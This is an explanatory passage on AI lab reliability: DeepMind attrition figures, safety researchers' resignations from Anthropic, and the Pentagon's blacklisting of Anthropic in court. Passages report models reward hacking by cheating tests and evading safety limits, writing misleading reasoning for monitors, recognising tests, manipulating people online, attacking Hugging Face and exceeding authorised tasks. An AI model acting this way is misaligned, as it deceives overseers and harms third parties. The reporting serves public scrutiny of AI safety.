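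A smaller number of people objected to Google's military work. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter of protest, and a group of London staff began seeking union recognition in May. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of objecting internally, including trying to win Dean's support. In Hirschman's terms, Turner chose exit after voice had failed. A partner that cared about this issue had a much earlier warning in February 2025, when Google removed from its published principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons.

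### Why Google's customers may notice little

The missed deadlines delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro, which customers did not yet have. In the meantime, Google kept selling its existing models and released three smaller ones. The low-priced Gemini model came out in October, two months after the change of leadership, though much of the work on it was probably done before Dean left.

Google can also withstand a weak year in AI research better than its rivals because it designs its own chips, runs its own cloud service and earns large profits from search advertising. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without it. Pichai (2026) reported in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year. That figure covers April to June, so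 it shows how strong the business was when people left, not how customers responded to the departures.

Investors reacted before customers could. Alphabet's shares fell more than 5% on the Monday after Jumper's announcement, although markets worldwide were also falling around then. The shares fell by about 5% again on 5 August.

That size is also a drawback for customers who need the best model. Current and former employees described DeepMind to Kahn as bureaucratic and risk-averse. Kahn also suggested that Google could rely on its distribution as long as its technology roughly matched its competitors'. A company that mainly wants its supplier to exist in five years can be fairly comfortable with that strategy, but a software company that needs the strongest coding model may have to buy from a lab with weaker finances.

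### Three measures and two publishers

Labs rarely publish their attrition rates, so outsiders estimate turnover from online profiles and other public information. Besides the attrition rate, they use the retention rate, which is the share of a group of hires still at the lab after a set time, such as two years. They also use the arrivals-to-departures ratio, which is the number of people a lab hired divided by the number who left over the same period.

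Zeki Data, a British company, used the ratio in an analysis it gave to Fortune in August 2026. It tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. Zeki Data (2025) says in its publicity that it uses its dataset to predict which technology companies will innovate. It benefits if people believe that staff movements predict a company's success, but this gives it no obvious reason to favour one lab over another.

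The best-known retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. It used LinkedIn profiles to calculate how many employees were still at each company after two years. SignalFire invests in AI start-ups and uses the same data to help them recruit, so its report also advertises a service it offers founders.

The table adds the yearly attrition that each set of figures implies.

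| Company | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth (Zeki) | Implied yearly attrition | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Implied yearly attrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% | 80% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | – | 64% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | – | 78% | 12% |

DeepMind is last by Zeki's ratio and almost first by SignalFire's retention rate, partly because SignalFire studied 2023 and 2024, before the worst of DeepMind's departures. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes SignalFire's Anthropic group as people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic only started in 2021, so that group was small. If it contained 200 people, the gap between 80% and 78% would be four people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention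 rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautioned that small headcounts and short histories made retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess.

### How fast growth raises the ratio

The ratio also depends on how fast a lab is growing. Suppose a lab starts the year with N people, hires H and loses L. Its attrition rate is a = L/N and its growth rate is g = (H − L)/N. Hires as a share of opening headcount are therefore g + a, and the ratio is

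H/L = (g + a)/a = 1 + g/a.

If two labs each start with 1,000 people and lose 100, both have 10% attrition. If one grows by 150%, it has hired 1,600 people, a ratio of 16 hires for each person who left. If the other grows by 10%, it has hired 200, a ratio of 2. Reading the ratio as a measure of loyalty would make the first lab seem eight times better at keeping people, even though staff were equally likely to leave either lab.

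Rearranging the formula gives a = g/(ratio − 1), so attrition can be estimated from Zeki's figures. It comes to about 7% for Anthropic (152% divided by 21) and about 21% for OpenAI (97% divided by 4.7). If Anthropic had kept its 7% attrition but grown only as fast as DeepMind, its ratio would have been about 5 instead of 22. Growth explains less of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic's growth rate, OpenAI's ratio would have been about 8 instead of 5.7.

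SignalFire's retention rates allow a rough check on Zeki's figures, which implied yearly attrition of 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. If 80% of Anthropic's hires remain after two years and the same proportion leaves each year, about 89% remain after one year, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. Yearly attrition is then about 11% at Anthropic, and the same calculation gives 18% at OpenAI. Both sources suggest that people left OpenAI at a higher rate than Anthropic, but the difference is larger in Zeki's figures.

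The figures should not match exactly, because they cover different periods and SignalFire counted all employees, while Zeki counted only researchers and engineers. Zeki's growth rates also appear to be yearly averages since 2022, while its ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI are for 2025. If Anthropic grew by 200% in 2025, its ratio would imply attrition of nearly 10%, and if it grew by 100%, slightly under 5%.

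The attrition rate also depends on which headcount is used. Some people who leave a fast-growing lab joined in the same year, so dividing by the opening headcount makes attrition look higher. Dividing by the average of the opening and closing headcounts would lower Anthropic's rate from 7% to about 4% and OpenAI's from 21% to about 14%.

The attrition calculation is useless for DeepMind because its growth rate and its ratio of hires to departures cover different periods. Growth of 27% implies attrition of 27% with the latest ratio of 2, but 2.5% with the 2023 ratio of 12. A partner would need growth and departures for the same year to know which estimate is closer.

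The formula can also help identify figures that don't fit together. SignalFire publishes its own hiring ratio, which its *Code, culture, and competitive edge* defines as the number of engineers a company hires for every one who leaves. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* gives SignalFire's 2025 ratios as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic that year was eight times higher. With 11% attrition, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that Anthropic's engineering staff grew by only 18%, which is hard to believe of a company expanding that quickly. The two firms must be counting different people or defining a hire differently, so a partner shouldn't compare one firm's ratio for one lab with the other firm's ratio for another.

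Anthropic's 80% retention is also less exceptional than it sounds. It implies yearly attrition of 11%, slightly above the rate of about 9% that SignalFire (2026) found among engineers at twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta. However, the Anthropic figure covers every kind of employee and only their first two years, when people may be more likely to find that a job doesn't suit them.

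### Is DeepMind losing more people or hiring fewer?

Zeki found that DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. The ratio could have fallen because hiring slowed or because more people left. If 20 people left in each quarter, hiring dropped from 240 to 40. If DeepMind instead hired 240 people in each quarter, departures rose from 20 to 120. That rise in departures should worry a partner much more than a hiring slowdown.

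Slower hiring has also reduced the ratio of hires to departures at start-ups. Walker (2025) found in *Startup Hiring vs Departures by Industry in H1 2021 and 2025* that financial technology start-ups hired 4.2 people per departure in early 2021, and that by early 2025 start-ups in many industries were shrinking.

DeepMind probably hired fewer people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Its share of research and engineering hires there fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki estimated that research and engineering hiring grew by 23% a year across the sector. If hiring in the region grew at the same rate, DeepMind's hires there fell by about 30%.

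The lab's growth also lowers the ratio, because a lab that doubles in size has twice as many leavers even if its attrition rate stays the same. At 27% a year, DeepMind would have roughly doubled between the two quarters. Together with a 30% fall in hiring, that would have brought the ratio from 12 down to about 4. For the ratio to reach 2, the attrition rate would also have had to double. This rough estimate applies one region's hiring to the whole lab, but it suggests that staff did become more likely to leave, though by far less than the sixfold fall in the ratio implies.

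Zeki's starting point may also have been unusual. Google merged its other main AI group, Google Brain, into DeepMind in April 2023. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as arrivals, the ratio for that quarter was far above normal.

Noncompete agreements make it harder to tell when people decided to leave. Nolan (2025) writes in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that DeepMind was reportedly paying some researchers their full salary for six to twelve months while barring them from joining a rival. Someone who resigned in the autumn of 2025 might still have appeared in public profiles as a DeepMind employee the following summer. A jump in departures could therefore reflect decisions that people made up to a year earlier.

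Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in language models and systems that handle images and sound, the skills most relevant to Gemini. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. But if DeepMind hired two people for each one who left, then for every 100 departures it lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31. Their number may therefore have risen while their share of the staff fell. The lab could still be worse off, because a new recruit doesn't immediately replace someone who has helped train several generations of Gemini.

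Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire had earlier found that nearly 11 engineers moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. Some of that imbalance comes from DeepMind's larger size. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, five would leave DeepMind for Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. SignalFire expected some imbalance for this reason but found its scale striking.

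### What an average hides about one researcher

Zeki excludes managers and executives, so its figures may not include the summer's most prominent departures. Jumper was a vice president, according to Stocktwits' *Did Google’s AI Ambitions Take A Hit Twice In A Week?*. Dean, as chief scientist, may also be excluded.

Including them would hardly change the result. The ten companies in Zeki's data average about 2,090 people in the jobs it tracks. At a lab of that size, one departure, no matter whose, adds about 0.05 percentage points to the attrition rate.

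Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) pointed out that leading researchers know which ideas are worth pursuing and how to run enormous experiments, and that they attract other scientists. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, followed him to Anthropic soon after. In an average, losing such a team counts as three separate departures.

Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind. The paper came out in 2021, so they left at a rate of about 11% a year, close to the 12% that SignalFire's retention rate implies for DeepMind as a whole. That rate is not unusual for DeepMind, but those who left included the scientist who had led the work, and three of them went to the same competitor.

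The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had also moved most of the paper's authors to other work over the previous year, including Gemini, nuclear fusion and its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Transfers within DeepMind would not have changed its attrition rate, but a drug company that relied on the AlphaFold team would have had to find new contacts even if nobody had resigned.

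## Anthropic, September 2026: a researcher resigns in protest

Anthropic loses a smaller share of its staff than its main rivals, according to both published estimates. On 8 September 2026 one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of it and kept their jobs, which was more unusual than the resignation.

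### What Coxon claimed

Coxon worked on pretraining, which meant making models more capable rather than checking whether they were safe. According to Huxiu's summary of a New York Magazine article, he joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. He had therefore worked at OpenAI for more than two years but at Anthropic for only four months when he resigned.

In the posts, which Revkin (2026) reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

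His evidence was mostly what he had heard and seen at work. He wrote that executives and senior researchers used moderate language with the press but expressed fear in private. He also said that models now recognise when researchers are testing them, which makes good test results less reassuring. But he gave no example of Anthropic breaking its own rules. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected it would have to cut corners if the race continued.

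Coxon was harsher when he testified to New York City Council on 5 October. He said the labs had a start-up's habit of moving fast and fixing things later, and that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). The first remark is hard to reconcile with what he had told Axios about Anthropic, unless he was thinking mainly of OpenAI.

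Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta told the same hearing that they were focused on safety. They could not put a number on the worst-case risk, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has a reliable way to calculate that number, and Coxon's estimate was a personal judgement.

### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to the resignation by saying "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*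 (2026).

Hubinger's two judgements are consistent because the larger risk comes from models that Anthropic and others have yet to build. They matter to different partners, since a company using Claude to process invoices this year is exposed to the current model, while a government planning its dependence on AI over the next decade has to consider later ones.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour and had no reliable way to align them. The computer scientist Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

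Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at Anthropic hold these fears and that the technical problem is unsolved. Hubinger did not endorse Coxon's accusation that the company was acting irresponsibly. Their estimates also concern different events, since people could lose control of AI without everyone dying.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said within days that AI development needed to slow down, as did Sam Altman and Elon Musk. The resignation may have prompted their statements, but they were also under other pressure. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and the Hugging Face attack had happened the same month. Nolan reported that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI had until then denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability, arguing that more powerful models usually follow instructions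 better.

### Benton, Engels and Zarkesh

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for the evaluator METR about ten days before Coxon resigned. Josh Engels left Google for METR too. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Benton argued that competition pushes every lab to spend too little on safety. Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet during the summer's incidents, and Benton thought the company had avoided an accident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck. Benton worried most that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out.

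Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a research infrastructure team, also left in late August but did not explain why until 26 November. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic's staff and leaders sincerely want to do good, and that this is part of the problem. If they are convinced that Anthropic is the most responsible lab, keeping it ahead seems like a moral duty, and they can justify weakening a safety policy to do so. They also have a reason to keep thinking badly of competitors, because Anthropic's speed would be harder to defend if OpenAI were equally careful.

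Zarkesh gave examples that a partner can look up. Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause its progress under certain conditions even if no other lab did. It had also decided to stop offering zero data retention, under which a lab does not store what a customer sends it, and then reversed that decision. Zarkesh counts the reversal as safety giving way to competition, presumably because a lab that keeps no records is less likely to spot misuse. But a bank with confidential data would probably welcome the reversal, so a lab that breaks a safety promise may be giving some customers what they asked for.

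The letter also credits Anthropic with making some sacrifices by delaying the pretraining of its next frontier model, moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, and letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

### What a low attrition rate hides

Coxon, Benton and Zarkesh all left within about two weeks, but a lab that has 2,000 researchers and engineers and loses 7% of them a year would lose about five every two weeks on average.

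People also stay for reasons other than confidence in their employer. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, which gave staff a strong financial reason to put off leaving. Coxon told Time magazine that many colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and decided to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as they could. Zarkesh found it hard to recognise a bias while surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people who shared it, and saw its extent only after leaving.

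Hubinger is the clearest example of what Anthropic's low attrition rate leaves out. In the retention figures he looks the same as a contented employee, but he believes the industry he works in has a more than one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. A partner could not have learned this from the rate. It came out when he replied to the resignation.

Partners learned much less from the resignation about the other parts of reliability. Coxon said nothing to suggest that Claude would stop working, that prices would rise or that Anthropic was hiding an incident from its customers.

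### How to weigh a public resignation

A partner who reads a resignation letter can ask whether the writer was in a position to know, what they gave up by speaking, and whether anyone can check the claims. It also helps to know whether people who stayed agree, and what the writer stands to gain. The table applies these tests to the three departures and to an earlier one. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril".

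| | Could see directly | Known cost | Most checkable claim | Support | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Pretraining at both labs | Anthropic shares two months from vesting | Senior staff fear what they are building | Hubinger and Marks | Public influence |
| Benton | Safety research at Anthropic | – | Anthropic's models manipulated people online | Anthropic's own report on the incidents | A job at METR |
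| Zarkesh | Research and infrastructure at Anthropic for almost two years | – | Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause | The published policy | – |
| Sharma | Safeguards research at Anthropic | – | None | – | Media attention |

Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning after four months, since staff must stay six months before any vest. The company was reportedly aiming for a valuation near $2 trillion at the time. He still owned OpenAI shares, which would probably lose value if governments forced the slowdown he wanted. His argument therefore went against his financial interests, which makes it difficult to dismiss his warning as marketing. His sacrifice, like Daniel Kokotajlo's larger one in 2024, is evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show whether he was right.

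Sharma had better access to Anthropic's safety work than Coxon did, but Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called Sharma's letter "painfully devoid of specifics", which left customers with nothing to ask the company about. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma reported being surprised by how widely people shared the letter and by invitations from podcasts and news programmes. That suggests attention was not the motive, although anyone who resigns in public now knows to expect it.

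Julie Menin, the speaker of New York City Council, said whistleblowers should be "protected, rewarded and heard" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Protection would encourage people with something important to report, including those who can't afford to lose their shares. But protection and rewards would also make a person's willingness to speak out less informative to a partner, who would have to rely more on the specific claims.

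Agreement from current staff is probably the most useful test, because they still have access to the facts and have a job to lose. But it is not independent confirmation. If Zarkesh is right about shared biases, colleagues can share exaggerated fear as easily as complacency.

### Doubts about models nobody outside can use

Staff at both companies soon voiced more specific doubts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two labs. They said many employees no longer believed their company's strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

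The sources described two technical problems. First, labs improve their models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around their safety restrictions. Second, researchers used to catch this by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models now show less of it, and some have written a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

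An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The second point is hard to dispute, because OpenAI had not released the models that attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face did not need to be a customer to be harmed by them.

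Anonymous sources do badly on some of the tests above. Readers can't tell what any of them saw or what they might gain, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. The two dozen people who agreed to talk to a reporter were also probably more worried than their colleagues. But the two companies did not dispute the central claim in their replies, and it fits what Hubinger and Marks had said under their own names. The interviews are also some evidence that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October had not silenced everyone there, though people spoke anonymously.

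For business customers, the practical consequence is delay. Some people at the labs want to keep the strongest models in-house and sell only products built on them, for fields such as science or office work. A software company that has promised clients a feature for next year, assuming a better model will be available by then, should have a version that works with the current one.

### Whether objectors should leave

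In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter published on 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argued that people who put safety first should no longer work at these companies. Bengio wrote that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio had once played down the dangers of AI to keep doing research, and suspected that lab staff were making the same mistake. The letter also invited them to join Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. Bengio was therefore also recruiting, though the argument doesn't depend on where people go.

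The obvious objection is Hirschman's point that exit can weaken voice. Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, 20 of whom would oppose a dangerous launch. If 15 of those 20 resign and the lab replaces them with people who would go along with it, the team still has 100 people but only 5 who would object. Benton described colleagues who stayed because they feared that less conscientious people would replace them. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

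The case for staying at a lab depends largely on whether internal objections work. Huxiu reports that several of the eight former lab employees interviewed by New York Magazine said leaders listened carefully, promised changes and then did not make them. If that is typical, a researcher who stays gives up the chance to warn the public and gets little in return. However, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety staff tested the model and found that it fell short, and outsiders could not have run those tests.

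Bengio's advice seems strongest for people in jobs like Coxon's, because a lab that loses a pretraining researcher loses some ability to build the next model but doesn't lose a safety check. If someone who can block a release leaves, the lab's partners lose a protection they may not have known they had. Benton's move to METR is a compromise, since an evaluator can keep objecting from outside, but only as long as the labs give evaluators access.

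### Is open disagreement a good sign?

Safety culture depends on staff speaking up and on managers acting. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that staff speak up at Anthropic. Weeks before the company's share sale, he told a huge audience that it had no plan for the most dangerous systems it might build, and Mills still described him as its alignment lead in late November. A partner should be more worried by a lab whose safety staff all sound satisfied, because nobody in the field has solved the problem they work on.

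This was a weak test of Anthropic's tolerance, however. Hubinger was repeating what the company has said since its founding, that AI could be catastrophic, and he praised its efforts in the same post. Anthropic's response to an employee who publicly opposed a particular launch, or named an executive who had overruled a safety team, would show much more about what the company permits.

The evidence on whether Anthropic's managers act is mixed. Delaying a pretraining run is expensive, but dropping the commitment to pause made it easier to avoid such costs in future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the company's safety culture relatively strong but inadequate, which is close to what Hubinger said from inside the company. A customer choosing between labs can reasonably give weight to that relative strength, but a government deciding how far any lab should be allowed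 to go has more reason to care whether the lab's safety culture is adequate.

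## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: a supplier judged a risk without a change of leaders

In March 2026, six months before Coxon resigned, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain and ordered Claude removed from its systems. It had signed a contract with the company worth up to $200 million about eight months earlier. No departure prompted the decision. Dario Amodei ran Anthropic throughout, and the two rules at the centre of the dispute had always been in the company's terms for military users.

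### From contract to ban

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. It comes from one of two lawsuits that Anthropic later brought. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support top secret work, and signed a two-year contract in July 2025. Anthropic's military terms were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a person's approval.

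In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract, so the dispute now affected much more than the portal.

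Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would issue a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he called the two threats contradictory, because the designation would label Anthropic a security risk while invoking the Act would treat Claude as essential to national security.

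The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that relied on it most, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within a week. Their staff lost a working product because of a government order, so Anthropic's outage logs would not have recorded a fault.

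### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. It had to use separate courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review decisions under the newer law.

| | Older defence law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
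|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage it, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The designation stays in force |

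In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and ruled against the government in August. She read the older law as aimed at covert acts, so a company that openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary" under it. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism protected by the First Amendment, and had acted without giving the company a chance to respond. Her ruling covered Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors as well.

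The Pentagon's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. According to Lin's order, the only remaining objection specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon did not trust it.

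The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges thought that financial harm to one company mattered less than the danger of courts managing military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, No. 26-1049 (D.C. Cir. 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and its restrictions had more than once stopped work that government users requested. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Anthropic would make Claude refuse something the military considered necessary. The majority quoted Anthropic's descriptions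 of how it trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of principles. Anthropic presents this training as a reason to trust Claude, but the majority used it as evidence of how much control the company has over the model.

Anthropic told the court that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military cannot use systems "trapped in amber". On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older, narrower law. The two courts therefore disagree mainly about why the Pentagon acted.

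Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" requires deception because it should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

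The majority has a point that Congress chose "any person" for the newer law when it could have repeated "an adversary". But its reading of "manipulate" has no obvious limit, because every software company decides what its product will and won't do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested that Congress had different threats in mind.

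On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

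### Obedience or stated limits

The Pentagon considers a supplier reliable if its product will do anything lawful that an officer asks. The appeals court majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief on the government's side, made a similar argument about the California ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may turn down the government's business, but thought a supplier creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a product that missions depend on.

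Anthropic believes a reliable supplier should state in advance what its product is not for, and then keep to that. Amodei said that the company had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit Claude's use "in an ad hoc manner". A commander who knows that Claude is not for autonomous strikes can plan to use something else. The alternative may be a supplier that agrees to everything and delivers a model that fails. In The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that the models are not reliable and that the other AI companies know it. He thinks Anthropic ran into the problem first because it was the first lab on the classified network.

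One episode makes Anthropic look less predictable than its own account suggests. Media reports cited in the D.C. case said that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns with a contractor, the software company Palantir, about the use of Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The company suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei confirmed before the ban that Anthropic had no objection. Until he did, the Pentagon could not be sure how Anthropic interpreted its own rules.

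In the other episode, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call Anthropic to ask for an exception to one of the two limits if it needed one. Anthropic presumably meant to be flexible, but a firm limit would have been more predictable for an officer who has minutes to act and can't know in advance how Anthropic will answer.

The Pentagon's example of an unexpected refusal is also fairly weak. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that there was no evidence the agency was dissatisfied. The incident shows that a refusal can surprise a legitimate customer. But Anthropic's contractual limits on weapons and surveillance did not cause it, so the "all lawful uses" clause would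 not have prevented it.

The clause stops the supplier from objecting, but it doesn't ensure that the model works. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model had trouble staying within authorised tasks, and no wording in a customer's contract would have fixed that. A military buyer that chose a supplier because it was willing to sign would still have to find out how the model behaves.

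The majority's argument is strongest on future models. A customer that keeps an installed version of Claude is safe from Anthropic's later decisions, but that version will soon be out of date. Lin gave weight to the Pentagon's testing of each new version and its control over when to install it. These controls guard well against obvious restrictions but less well against hidden behaviour because, as Coxon warned, models can now recognise when they are being tested. The same problem applies to models from every lab, so it is a reason for more testing rather than for excluding one supplier.

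Anthropic's refusal could either reassure or worry its other partners. A bank or foreign government that depends on the company's published limits has seen it keep two of them, even though it lost a large contract and ended up in a fight with the president. This is some of the best evidence that Anthropic keeps its promises, although it dropped its commitment to pause development only two days before Amodei's public refusal. A customer whose own work might conflict with the limits has learned that Anthropic may not give way.

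### A contract term or a public quarrel

Anthropic would probably have lost its Pentagon business even if Amodei had never given an interview. Hegseth's January order covered every AI supplier, and xAI and Google accepted the military's terms. The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

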